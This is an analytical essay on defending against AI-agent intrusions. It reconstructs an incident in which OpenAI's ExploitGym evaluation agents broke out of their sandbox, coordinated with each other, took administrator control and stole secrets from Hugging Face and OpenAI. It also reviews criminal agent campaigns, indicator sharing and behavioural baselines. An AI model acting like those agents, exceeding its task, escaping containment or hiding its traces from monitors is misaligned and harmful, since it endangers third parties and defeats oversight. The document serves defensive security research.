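Some of the tools also varied. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, an article sponsored by a security vendor, describes two public repositories where the agents stored working files. The vendor retrieved 510 files, which the agents had uploaded in under nine hours. The files included four separate command-and-control programs, so a defender with the hash of only one would have missed the other three.

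This is good evidence for the replacement view's claim about attacking agents, at least for addresses and files. However, OpenAI reports that the control program on Hugging Face's servers checked a public dataset for new commands at regular five-second intervals. Defenders have long searched for connections that repeat at fixed intervals, because malware also has to fetch instructions. The timing might therefore have been more useful to them than the addresses, which revealed little.

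### Hugging Face's detection

Hugging Face credits its own AI with first detecting the intrusion. Its anomaly-detection software uses a language model to triage telemetry, and the company says the software found the compromise by correlating several signals that might each have looked harmless alone.

The technical account is less flattering, at least in noze's summary. Several layers of security software, including the SIEM, produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised the severity of the alerts as they should have, and the signals were not correlated while the agents were still spreading. The two accounts are compatible if the correlation succeeded late. Hugging Face's disclosure gives no time for it, but the last recovered action came on 13 July, after the security team had cut the agents' network access. By then the agents had been reading files from the company's servers for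 more than two days.

The agents did much of their spreading over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that at least part of the delay came from slow paging.

The investigators then had to work out what the intruder had done. While stopping the intrusion, they retrieved some of the agents' logs from a computer outside Hugging Face that the agents had used as a base. They first sent the material to commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. noze names the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. With it, the team did in hours what it says would usually have taken days, and the stolen credentials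 in the logs never left the company.

This success was partly luck. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets. Intelliway reports that the key needed to read the rest was in the agents' own logs. Hugging Face would have recovered much less if the agents had kept the key elsewhere or deleted the logs. The figure of 17,600 therefore covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, and the true total may be higher.

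### OpenAI's alert of 19 July

OpenAI had received several warnings by then. Around 26 May, one of its internal teams saw an agent exchanging messages through a shared server and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which services answer. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and discovered the messages. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

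The shared server failed late on 4 July after agents had used it heavily for days, and another alert followed on 5 July. This time responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control. They took the server offline, revoked credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and within a day agents were on the internet again. OpenAI writes that its incident response leaders had not understood the significance of the messages between agents, and it accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

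The alert that finally led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged that roles associated with the internal server were making unusual API requests concerning accounts and their permissions. Denning proposed a similar kind of detection in 1987.

But the calls came from agents that were attacking OpenAI's own research infrastructure, which OpenAI describes as separate from the intrusion at Hugging Face. The tool had not detected that intrusion, which had ended six days earlier. Responders began to stop the evaluation runs at 17:37, by which time an agent had read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's stores. They found a connection with Hugging Face only after they followed the traces further.

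### How the two investigations met

The companies had already been in contact on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, when OpenAI asked as a customer whether the intrusion had affected its data. Neither yet knew that they were dealing with the same agents. Hugging Face had recorded many thousands of the intruder's actions and could describe its behaviour well, but did not even know which model was behind the intrusion.

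OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents on 20 July through three ordinary traces: Hugging Face credentials, a server hostname and an account on a third-party storage service. OpenAI's responders found the credentials while examining the account, which the agents had used to store stolen data and tools, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. It told OpenAI that its investigation had also turned up the same account and the hostname of OpenAI's server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says his favourite detail is that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking for the credentials to be revoked. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community*, citing Reuters, reports that the attacker remained unidentified for about a week.

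The agents changed many of their addresses but used the same storage account from 9 to 13 July because it was available and worked. The hostname belonged to OpenAI's infrastructure and was not theirs to change. Once the companies compared their findings, they learned more about who was responsible from a few matching strings than they had from thousands of recorded commands.

This supports the extension view only up to a point. The traces linked two records of a single campaign after it was over, but such traces may not help a company recognise another campaign. A criminal who rented servers under a false name would have left a hostname that identified nobody. Hugging Face and OpenAI also each held half of the evidence, and nobody matched the halves until someone at OpenAI got in touch about the credentials.

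### Would existing rules have caught it?

Elastic set out to show that detection rules already available to its customers would have covered much of the intrusion. It divided the published accounts into stages and matched each stage to rules. One group of rules, for instance, should fire when a processing server starts a command shell or downloads a program. Others are designed to detect programs that collect credentials, the use of stolen credentials, and connections to unusual destinations. Elastic lists 22 rules for the stages in which the agents moved through clusters and cloud accounts.

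The agents' techniques make this plausible. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* breaks the intrusion into seven steps and matches each to a long-established ATT&CK technique. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise attributes the novelty to the operator's speed and autonomy, not its techniques. Elastic also lists behaviors that suggest the operator is an agent, such as repeating an action that has already succeeded.

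Elastic, however, worked from public accounts rather than running its rules on Hugging Face's telemetry, and it used mock data to demonstrate how its language-model software would combine the alerts. It does not claim to cover every variant the agents tried, or agents built to evade its rules. It also sells the rules. Its mapping shows that a rule exists for a type of action, but not that an analyst would have received a usable alert. Judging that would require knowing how often the same 22 rules fire in an ordinary week at a company like Hugging Face, which Elastic does not report.

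Several of the rules also depend on baselines. They flag an account's first request of a certain kind, or a request from an unusual program or a new source. They can work on Hugging Face's processing servers because those servers ran conventional software that did much the same job each day. If the company had used AI agents to process the datasets, a first-time request would have been weaker evidence of an intruder. The case therefore shows that agents can stand out against the regular behaviour of ordinary programs, but it provides very little evidence about whether a hijacked agent would stand out against its own past behaviour.

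Hugging Face provides better evidence for the extension view. Its existing software produced signals from real telemetry during the intrusion, without any special preparation for agents. Someone still had to connect those signals and act on them.

### Surprises and ordinary mistakes

OpenAI failed to predict that agents in separate evaluation runs would work together, and its controls on the shared server reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. It also had not intended to set tasks that no agent could complete. In its internal tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 per cent) have never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed in their messages.

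That figure makes the agents' behaviour look less arbitrary. They went furthest outside their instructions when they had no legitimate way to finish. A tester who knew which tasks were impossible could have guessed which runs needed watching, even if they couldn't guess what the agents would try. But OpenAI worked this out afterwards, and such a pattern is much easier to find when the investigator knows what happened.

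The decision of 27 June was a different sort of failure. The monitoring tool raised an alert and responders identified the cause, but the run continued. OpenAI does not explain the advice. One possible reason is that a port sweep looks less alarming in a test of hacking ability, which is meant to produce such behaviour, than it would on an office computer. If so, the mistake was only partly procedural, because the responders had an accurate description of the agents' actions but no clear line between the test and an attack.

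Stopping the run would probably not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI stopped the activity on 5 July, repaired the server, and then restarted the evaluations with agents that soon found another route. Stopping one run would have helped only if someone had also asked why agents kept looking for a way out.

Hugging Face's problems were mostly familiar. An account had far more access than it needed, and nobody raised the severity of important alerts. The company could have corrected either problem without knowing anything about AI agents. The flaws in its dataset software were new to defenders, but human intruders also use unknown flaws. The SC Media commentary *Why human-speed defense has failed* reads Hugging Face's disclosure as an admission that a capable person could have found the flaws. It still argues that the agents changed the situation, because a person could not have kept up thousands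 of failed attempts for days.

OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced, which examines its models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it made this assessment in hindsight, and it does not say how many false alarms the monitoring would have produced in the preceding weeks.

Neither company's account establishes how often agents behave this way. OpenAI's models were running without the safeguards it uses in its products, and in its later experiments their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI restored the instructions and software that normally surround them. The agents were also looking for benchmark answers, so they had no obvious reason to stay hidden in Hugging Face's network for months, as a spy would, or to encrypt its files for ransom. A defender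 facing either kind of attack would see different telemetry. The comparison with a human intruder is also hypothetical, because no human team attacked the same servers with the same alerts and on-call staff in place.

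## Whether indicators and threat intelligence still carry over between attacks

The hostname and storage account linked OpenAI's investigation to Hugging Face's a week after the attack had ended. An indicator can protect the next victim only if that victim receives it while the attacker is still using it.

In *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), a blog post, Bianco first ranked traces by how hard they are for attackers to change. The post followed a report by the security company Mandiant on a Chinese espionage group. Bianco noticed that defenders were searching their networks for the domain names in one of the report's appendices, but few discussed another appendix, which described the traces of more than 40 of the group's tools. He thought they had their priorities wrong, because the group could replace a domain far more easily than a tool.

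### What each level costs an agent

File hashes are at the bottom of the Pyramid of Pain. They are the most accurate indicators, since two different files almost never share a hash, but changing a single bit of a file completely changes its hash. Attackers don't need to reuse the same files in each break-in, and an agent that writes a new program for each victim produces a new hash each time.

Bianco wrote in 2013 that any reasonably advanced attacker could change IP addresses at will and would hardly notice losing one. An agent has to connect from some address, but it can rent, borrow or steal one.

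Domain names are slightly harder to replace, because somebody has to register, pay for and host them, and in 2013 a new one could take a day or two to become visible across the internet. An agent can avoid all of this by passing messages through a well-known public service, as the agents at Hugging Face did.

Bianco's Pyramid of Pain puts network and host artifacts in the middle. These are distinctive marks that an attacker's activity leaves in traffic or on a machine, such as a misspelt program name in web requests or a file in an odd folder. When a defender blocks one, the attacker has to work out which mark the defender detected and change it. An agent can make the change in seconds, but it may still struggle to identify the mark, because attackers are rarely told why a connection was blocked.

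Tools are one level higher. An attacker who loses a tool has to find or write another and learn to use it, and agents reduce this work more than any other. A model can write a replacement password stealer in minutes and needs no practice with it. The software that runs the agent is also a tool, but the agent is less likely to rewrite it during an attack.

Tactics, techniques and procedures, the attacker's ways of working, are at the top of Bianco's Pyramid of Pain. One of his examples is pass-the-hash, in which an intruder logs in with a stolen, scrambled form of a password. A defender who can recognise pass-the-hash in Windows logs doesn't need to know which program carried it out. Bianco considered this kind of detection the most painful for attackers because it forces them to learn new behaviour, which takes people a long time. A language model has already been trained on descriptions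 of most published techniques and can switch from one to another in a single turn of its loop.

A trace might recur across attacks because changing it takes a lot of work or because the task requires it. Agents weaken the first reason at nearly every level but do not affect the second.

### Rotation and speed

Suppose a campaign attacks the same number of organisations every day for 30 days, always from one address. The first victims identify the address and share it at the end of day 3. The organisations due to be attacked in the remaining 27 days, or 90 per cent of the targets, can then block it if they receive the warning.

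The warning helps nobody if the attacker changes address every day, because by the end of day 3 the attacker has abandoned all three addresses used so far. It is also useless if the attacker keeps a single address but finishes every attack within two days. The indicator is then still accurate, but every target has already been attacked.

If defenders need *s* days to find and share an indicator, the attacker uses each indicator for *L* days and the campaign lasts *D* days, the largest share of targets they can warn is

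max(0, 1 − *s* / min(*L*, *D*)).

Rotation shortens *L* and speed shortens *D*, and they need different remedies. Against rotation, defenders can share something higher up the pyramid that doesn't change daily, such as a recurring artifact, which brings the figure back to 90 per cent. This doesn't help against a two-day campaign, because any trace shared on day 3 arrives too late, so defenders have to share faster. Cutting the delay from three days to three hours would let them warn up to 94 per cent of that campaign's targets. The same delay would let them warn up to 88 per cent under daily rotation, but they would have to discover 30 addresses instead of one.

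A behaviour rule that a company already runs can work in either case, since it needs no news from other victims.

### Addresses and files in real intrusions

Michael Clark, who directs threat research at the cloud security company Sysdig, recorded a short intrusion with fast rotation. On 10 May 2026 an intruder used a known flaw in marimo, a program for writing and running Python code, to get into an exposed server. The intruder found cloud credentials there, used them to fetch a login key for a second server, and from that server copied an internal database. Clark calls it the first intrusion his team had captured that was driven by an AI agent.

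Clark (2026) reports in *AI agent at the wheel* that the intruder sent 12 requests to the cloud provider's store of secrets in 22 seconds, from 11 different addresses. It routed them through Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' small programs at many locations on Cloudflare's network. A rule that counts requests from each address would have found at most two from any of them. Clark says the whole operation took under an hour, though the times he gives span about 69 minutes. If the intruder had run it against a hundred companies at once, defenders would have had roughly an hour to share threat intelligence.

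Some indicators stayed the same. Both sessions on the marimo server came from the same address in Indonesia, and all eight logins to the second server used the same stolen key. The victim could therefore have linked those logins by the key, even though they came from six addresses. But the key would not have helped another company recognize the attacker.

Mandiant investigated another case in the second quarter of 2026. An attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up several agents there, which stole thousands of other organisations' credentials in under six hours. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), the agents changed addresses without human involvement, and the attack traffic came from the breached organisation's own legitimate addresses. A later target that shared those addresses as indicators would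 have been blacklisting another victim.

For files, the most alarming examples are programs that prompt a language model to rewrite their code. Google found one, PROMPTFLUX, in June 2025. One version prompts Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's entire source code every hour, so a hash of the file would be out of date within the hour. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) classes PROMPTFLUX as experimental and reports that the samples could not compromise a victim's device or network. In one version, the developer had disabled the self-updating function. The hourly version also instructs Gemini to preserve the key the program uses to contact it. That key is an excellent indicator, and Google could disable the associated accounts.

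The Russian state group APT28 deployed the PROMPTSTEAL malware against Ukraine. The malware used a model on Hugging Face to write Windows commands for collecting documents. The commands could differ each time, but the prompts were fixed and specified a particular folder where everything should be saved, so a defender could search for that folder without knowing what commands the model would write.

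By May 2026 Google knew of more malware families that used models for disguise, though Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still called the work "often experimental". One of them, LONGSTREAM, checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time, apparently to make the malware look like dull administrative code. PROMPTSPY, which is Android spyware, may be more troublesome for people who share indicators, because its operators can replace its command server and model access keys while it is running, without installing a new copy. This is ordinary software engineering, and it defeats a list of server addresses whether or not the malware uses a model.

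### Operators who reuse things anyway

An attacker who can change everything between attacks may still reuse familiar tools. In September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 using the company's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. The group got into a handful of them. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Yet the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security testing tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. Defenders have had years to learn what those tools look like in telemetry.

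Anthropic's account is of limited use as threat intelligence. It contains no file hashes, addresses or domains, so a company that Anthropic did not contact has nothing specific to search for, and outside analysts cannot match the campaign against their own records. Anthropic says it notified affected organisations and shared information with authorities and industry partners. It infers the AI's share of the work from the number, speed and pattern of requests, which it does not publish in detail. A rate of several requests a second shows that software was issuing them, but it is weaker evidence of how much a person had planned in advance. Anthropic reports that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work. The operators had to check its results, which is one reason to doubt that they would let it redesign their tools for every victim.

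JADEPUFFER is a better test of reuse because Sysdig saw it twice. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) gives that name to an operator whose agent broke into a server running Langflow, a framework for building applications with language models. The agent then attacked a separate production server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration items and left a ransom note. It displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so paying the ransom would not have brought the data back.

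Clark published the operator's source address and contact email in early July 2026. Later that month the operator returned to the same Langflow server from the same address. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) gives enough detail to compare the two visits by level of the pyramid.

| Level | Kept | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes | None reported | New ransomware, which common threat intelligence tools did not recognise |
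| Addresses | Source address | Separate server for delivering the ransomware |
| Artifacts | Contact email | Ransom notes in files instead of a database table |
| Tools | Python scripts written during the attack | Compiled encryption program with a companion key generator |
| Techniques | Entry through the same Langflow flaw, search for credentials | Breaking out of a container to reach the host machine, encrypting files |

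When the operator came back, anyone who had loaded Clark's first list of indicators would have matched the address, but a list of hashes would have missed the ransomware.

The new ransomware also suggests that agents won't make all tools disposable. In under six minutes during the second visit, the agent wrote and corrected a series of scripts for breaking out of the container, and defenders can't expect to see those exact scripts again. But the operator had also replaced improvised encryption scripts with a finished program that had its own options and campaign labels, which Clark interprets as investment in a reusable tool. A reused program leaves some of the same traces in each attack. Clark published a detection rule that looks for folder names embedded in the ransomware's code, which should remain when the operator builds a new version.

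Two visits to one server are not enough to show how many other victims a warning would have protected. The server also seems to have been a decoy, since Clark mentions text planted for the agent to read and a confined environment that logged what the agent took. If so, the return fits Bianco's prediction that agents will fall for honeypots, although the evidence comes from one operator and a person may have chosen to come back.

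One of the published indicators, the Bitcoin address in the ransom note, may not belong to anyone connected with the attack. It is a standard example in Bitcoin documentation, which appears many times in language models' training data, but it is also a live wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin. Clark cannot tell whether the operator controls the wallet or the agent filled in a stranger's address from its training data. A human criminal might also mistype an address, but would probably be trying to enter their own.

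The flaw itself was the most durable piece of intelligence in the case. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed it among vulnerabilities that attackers were exploiting in May 2025, more than a year before JADEPUFFER used it. The later attack on the production server also relied on old weaknesses, including a default signing key that had been public since 2020. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says that attackers are mostly going after known, unfixed problems, only faster and on a larger scale. Whether an attacker changes address every two seconds matters little to defenders who read such lists and install the updates.

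That advantage lasts only if they install updates before attackers exploit the flaws. In November 2026, Google described a server running exploit_agent, a framework that compares a web application's code before and after a security update, looks for the flaw the update fixed, and then writes and runs an attack that exploits it.

### How much there was to lose

Shared indicators already missed a great deal before AI agents. Companies, volunteers and governments distribute these indicators in regularly updated lists called threat feeds. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li et al., 2019) compared many feeds and found that most entries appeared in only one. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared the paid services of two leading vendors and found almost no overlap, even for attackers that both vendors claimed to track.

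A small overlap can mean that each list covers few of the indicators in use. Suppose two vendors each list 1,000 indicators and have 30 in common. If each list were an independent random sample of all the indicators in use, the total would be about 1,000 × 1,000 / 30, or 33,000, and each vendor would cover 3 per cent of it. Real vendors watch different customers and regions, which reduces the overlap and makes this estimate of the total too high. Some entries may also be mistakes that a competent vendor would not list. Even so, a company that buys one feed cannot safely assume it will hear about most attacks.

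If a threat intelligence feed catches 5 per cent of the attacks on a company and attackers' use of AI agents halves that figure, the company loses 2.5 percentage points of detection, which would be a poor reason to redesign its security. Organisations that share indicators within one industry and face the same few attackers would lose more, because their indicators are more relevant to begin with.

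Customers also use feeds to save analysts' time, which the security staff whom Bouwman and colleagues interviewed seemed to care about more than coverage. An analyst can use an indicator to link a strange connection to a known campaign and decide what to check next. Responders can also use it to find every affected machine inside a single company. That search still works when attackers write new tools for each victim, but it becomes harder when they write new tools for each machine. The agents at Hugging Face rebuilt their tools in every sandbox.

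Agents can also add useless material to shared threat intelligence. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that hundreds of non-working exploits appeared online after the developers of PHP, a language used by many websites, fixed two flaws in October 2026. Google attributes such exploits to language models. Defenders had to check each one, so language models, which already leave defenders less time to share intelligence, may also make sharing it slower.

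### Traces that reveal an agent

Agents leave some traces that people and conventional scripts rarely do. Elastic's list of signs from the Hugging Face intrusion includes repeating actions that had already succeeded, and Clark's cases contain similar signs.

The marimo intruder's commands included a note in Chinese that translates as "See what else we can do." A person might type that, but this note arrived in a rapid series of command blocks from six addresses. The intruder also printed separators between command results, which help a program split one long text into separate answers but aren't necessary for a person reading a screen. Several commands limited their output to between 10 and 40 lines, which makes sense for a model that can take in a limited amount of text at once.

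Clark's remaining argument is weaker. He says the intruder guessed which tables the database contained, because nothing on the server identified the application. But the intruder had requested a list of the tables eight seconds earlier and could have read the names from the reply. An agent could have done either, but a script could also have listed the tables and copied those with promising names.

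JADEPUFFER's code had comments explaining why each target was worth destroying, which few people would bother to add to a command they meant to run once. The agent also mixed competence with odd errors. After gaining full access to a database, it created an administrator account with a password that didn't work, probably because it had stored a blank value. It diagnosed the problem and submitted a correct fix 31 seconds after the failed login.

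Other traces come from the software around the model. Google found an attackers' server holding files called AGENTS.md and KNOWLEDGE.md and a folder for the agent program OpenClaw. The configuration of exploit_agent included the framework's name and labeled the operation a pilot. JADEPUFFER's ransomware accepted a task label as an option. Investigators find some of these traces only when they gain access to the attacker's own machines, so those traces are more useful for explaining an operation than for detecting it from the victim's side.

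How long such traces last probably depends on why they are there. An operator can remove the comments by telling the model not to write any. The separators and short outputs help the agent read results, so removing them would require changing how it reads them, which is a modest programming job. Trial and error is harder to remove because it is how an agent copes with a system it has never seen. Defenders may therefore still see quick, specific corrections after failures, even when the other traces are gone.

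Google says that current attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and expects both the models and the frameworks to become stealthier. For instance, an operator could make an agent wait several minutes between commands so that it looks more like a person. The campaign would then take longer, which would give defenders more time to share indicators. Attackers will find it easier to hide one trace at a time than to be fast, quiet and economical at the same time.

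Published cases probably overstate how recognisable agents are. Clark could identify agents only where they left evidence, and would have recorded an agent that left none as a person or a script. The traces also show only that an agent was at work, not that it was doing harm. A company whose own developers run agents will see some of the same behaviour every day.

### Many attackers with the same habits

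The analysts' practice of filing behaviour under the group responsible gets into difficulty when unrelated attackers use the same agent.

Google has seen financially motivated criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups experimenting with open-source attack frameworks such as ARTEX, PentAGI and HexStrike AI. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. A company that detects ARTEX might be facing extortion or spying. Either intruder would look for passwords, but the company would want to protect its backups from an extortionist and its confidential documents from a spy.

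Suppose an unusual way of naming files appears in 80 per cent of one group's intrusions and 2 per cent of everyone else's. If an analyst initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the group is responsible, finding such files should raise the estimate to about 82 per cent. But if every group has adopted a framework that names files this way, and the pattern appears in 80 per cent of all intrusions, finding it should leave the estimate at 10 per cent. A rule that looks for the pattern would then detect more intrusions but no longer help identify who was responsible.

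Analysts may also mistake a known group for a new actor if it switches to a different model or framework, because its habits may change suddenly. Exploit_agent was connected to several models at once. In the JADEPUFFER case, Clark considered the contact email the strongest link between the two visits, even though he had a detailed record of how the agent behaved. Emails, payment accounts and choices of target come from the operator, so they may be better evidence of who is responsible than the agent's commands.

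Model providers have intelligence that victims lack. Anthropic could track GTG-1002 through its Claude accounts and ban them. Google learned an Iranian state group's command server domain and encryption key because someone in the group had pasted a script containing both into Gemini and asked for help. Such information can connect attacks that left no common traces on victims' systems. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 labels in the same GTG series under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026, which suggests that Anthropic tries to distinguish its customers by something other than the model they use. Some of the labels may be unrelated to intrusions.

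Attackers can avoid this scrutiny by running an open-weight model on their own machines, or make it less effective by using stolen accounts. Mandiant responded to several cases in 2026 in which thieves ran up bills on victims' model accounts, sometimes more than $100,000 in a day, and Google describes underground shops that resell such access. A provider investigating an attack that used resold access might first identify the company whose account was stolen.

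### Measuring how long indicators last

To find out how much agents have changed the reuse of indicators, researchers would need to compare how long attackers use each indicator, and how many victims it connects, in agent-run and human-run campaigns. For each one, they would record the first and last use, the date someone shared it, and the number of organisations attacked before and after that date. They would compare campaigns by the same kind of attacker, since an espionage group and a ransomware gang have different reasons to keep a server, and would report hashes, addresses, artifacts and tools separately.

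It is hard to determine which campaigns were agent-run. If researchers rely on verbose comments and other careless traces, they will select careless operators, who are also likely to reuse an address. Account records from model providers or files from captured servers would be a better basis. Researchers would also need to link attacks by the same operator without using the indicators they are measuring. Clark linked JADEPUFFER's visits by an email address. If the operator had changed the email, the source address and the target, researchers might have recorded the second visit as a new attacker's and failed to count the replaced indicators.

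Indicators still in use when the study ends also need care. An address first seen three days before the end may disappear the next day or last for a year, so counting its lifetime as three days would make attackers seem to change addresses faster than they do. The statistical methods medical researchers use for patients still alive at the end of a trial would work here.

If addresses and hashes lasted hours in agent-run campaigns while traces of frameworks lasted months, defenders would have good reason to share the framework traces and spend less effort on addresses and hashes. If every kind of trace disappeared before organisations could pass it on, little besides news of flaws and techniques would be worth sharing. If the lifetimes were about the same as in human-run campaigns, it would probably be because most operators, like JADEPUFFER's, leave an old address in place until somebody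 blocks it.

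## Whether an agent's normal behaviour can be learned

Unlike an indicator, a baseline can catch an attacker who reuses nothing from earlier attacks, provided that the agent's past behaviour predicts its future behaviour. Sharad and Willbanks both expect that it will, but give no measurements. Since late 2025, a few researchers have measured this, either by running the same agents repeatedly and counting the differences or by training detectors on agents' recorded actions.

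### Building a baseline

An analyst first chooses features, such as the number of files an account reads in an hour. Software then estimates the distribution of each feature from past records. In the simplest case it computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, which measures how far the values typically lie from the mean. It scores each new value *x* by its distance from the mean in standard deviations,

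*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ,

and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold, commonly three.

Suppose an alert fires when an account's hourly file reads are more than three standard deviations above its average. A service account, which a program uses rather than a person, averages 100 reads an hour with a standard deviation of 5. If it reads 150 files in an hour, it is 10 standard deviations above average, and the alert fires. An AI agent also averages 100 reads an hour, but some of its jobs need 20 and others 220, so its standard deviation is 60. For the agent, 150 reads is only 0.83 standard deviations above average, and no alert fires. The service account can reach 115 reads an hour without an alert, and the agent can reach 280. In an average hour, a thief could therefore add 15 reads to the service account's total or 180 to the agent's without triggering an alert.

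A lower threshold doesn't help much. To catch the agent's 150 reads, it would have to be less than 0.83 standard deviations above the mean, and if the hourly counts followed a bell curve, about one ordinary hour in five would then trigger an alert. The bell curve also fits such an agent poorly, since it implies that the agent reads fewer than zero files in about 5 per cent of hours. Analysts can avoid assuming a bell curve by setting the threshold at a high percentile of the recorded hourly counts. But estimating the 99.9th percentile takes well over 1,000 hours (about six weeks) of records, and the agent has to stay the same throughout.

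Counts ignore the order in which things happen. For sequences, software can estimate how likely each action is given the ones before it, and score the action by its surprise,

*S* = −log₂ *p*(action | preceding actions).

If an agent looks up the order half the time after opening a customer's complaint, the lookup scores 1 bit. An action it takes at that point once in 1,000 cases scores about 10 bits.

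Variability weakens this score less than it weakens the *z*-score. If an agent uses six tools equally often, its choice among them is as unpredictable as possible, yet each choice scores only 2.6 bits. An action it has almost never taken still scores 10 bits. Varied behaviour can therefore hide an attack only if the attack consists of actions the agent often takes.

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr, Somayaji and Longstaff showed that a program's normal behaviour can be learned. They recorded the system calls of programs such as sendmail, which delivers email, and used a short sliding window to collect the patterns in which calls followed one another. In normal use, a program produced a small and stable set of patterns. Several known attacks produced patterns outside that set, so counting mismatches revealed them. The method ignored the arguments of the calls,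 so opening a harmless file looked the same as opening a password file. It still detected the attacks they tried because those attacks also disturbed the order of the calls.

An agent's tool calls resemble system calls in that each has a name and some arguments, but no fixed code determines their order.

### Differences between runs of one task

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave agents 200 questions that each required facts from more than one document. The agents could search, retrieve a document or answer. Each of four models attempted every question ten times, for 8,000 runs in total. Ten runs of the same question produced on average 2.3 different sequences of actions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 with GPT-5, 3.2 with Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 with Llama 3.1 70B. On short tasks, these agents mostly kept to a handful of sequences, although an agent with even a few tools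 could in theory produce an enormous number.

The models' behaviour varied more on longer tasks. Mehta also had them fix 50 software bugs from a command line, with five attempts at each. The standard deviation of the number of steps was 18 per cent of the mean for Claude, 30 per cent for GPT-5, 47 per cent for Gemini and 69 per cent for Llama. If file reads varied as much as steps, and an agent averaged 100 reads, a threshold three standard deviations above the mean would be about 153 reads with Claude and 307 with Llama. The 60 per cent in the worked example is therefore realistic but towards the high end. A live agent's tasks would also change from hour to hour, which would widen the spread further.

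Lowering the temperature removes some of this variation. In a small test with 20 questions and five runs of each, Claude and Gemini always repeated the same sequence for a given question at temperature zero, but GPT-5 still averaged 1.4 different sequences per question and Llama averaged 2.3.

How consistent an agent appears also depends on what the baseline describes. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six models carry out 19 office tasks ten times each, with simulated tools that always gave the same reply to the same request. Yagubyan compared the lists of tool names from two runs by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer list. Subtracting the result from 1 gave a similarity score, where 1 means the lists are identical. The average score was 0.87. For the arguments passed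 to the tools, the average share that matched at the same step was only 0.69. For example, two runs might both search the email archive and then create a calendar entry, but with different search terms and a different title.

These figures are encouraging for anyone who wants to learn which tools an agent uses. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, and most tasks took only two or three calls, so the study provides little evidence about tasks that take fifty calls.

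Yagubyan also found that models failed more often when their choice of tools varied between runs. When a model's runs of a task scored at least 0.90 for similarity, 90 per cent succeeded, compared with 61 per cent of other runs. Differences in the arguments passed to tools had no clear connection with success. A monitor that watches the order of tools may therefore flag many agents that are failing at their task, along with any that have been hijacked.

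Adding up many runs makes behaviour look steadier. Suppose an agent completes 25 independent jobs an hour and reads four files on average for each, with a standard deviation of 2.4. Each job is as erratic as the agent in the worked example, since 2.4 is 60 per cent of four. But the hourly total averages 100 with a standard deviation of only 12, so the threshold is 136 instead of 280. However, one bad job can disappear in the total. If a hijacked job reads 20 extra files, it is about 8 standard deviations above the average job but raises the hourly total by only 1.7 standard deviations. The analyst may therefore need an hourly baseline to notice a steady leak and a per-job baseline to notice a single theft.

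### Changes of model, instructions and work

Neither Mehta nor Yagubyan studied an agent before and after an update, which makes records of its earlier behaviour out of date. Mehta's bug-fixing experiment gives some idea of how large the change could be, because all four models ran in identical software. GPT-5 took 10.5 steps on average, while Gemini took 81.8.

If a company learned a baseline from GPT-5 and then switched to Gemini, then on Mehta's figures an ordinary Gemini run would score about 22, and nearly every run would raise an alert. The opposite switch would be more dangerous because attacks could go unnoticed. With a baseline learned from Gemini, the threshold would be near 197 steps, so a hijacked GPT-5 agent could take ten times its usual number of steps and score only 0.6. Switching suppliers is a bigger change than most updates, and a new version of the same model might change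 the agent's behaviour much less.

An agent's behaviour also depends on how clear its instructions are. Yagubyan included some deliberately vague requests, such as help with preparing for tomorrow's meetings. Similarity in the choice of tools was 0.89 for the clearer tasks and 0.79 for the vague ones, and similarity in arguments was 0.72 and 0.52. The comparison was between different tasks rather than two wordings of the same task, but the results suggest that an employee who loosens an agent's instructions could widen its normal range of behaviour without changing the software.

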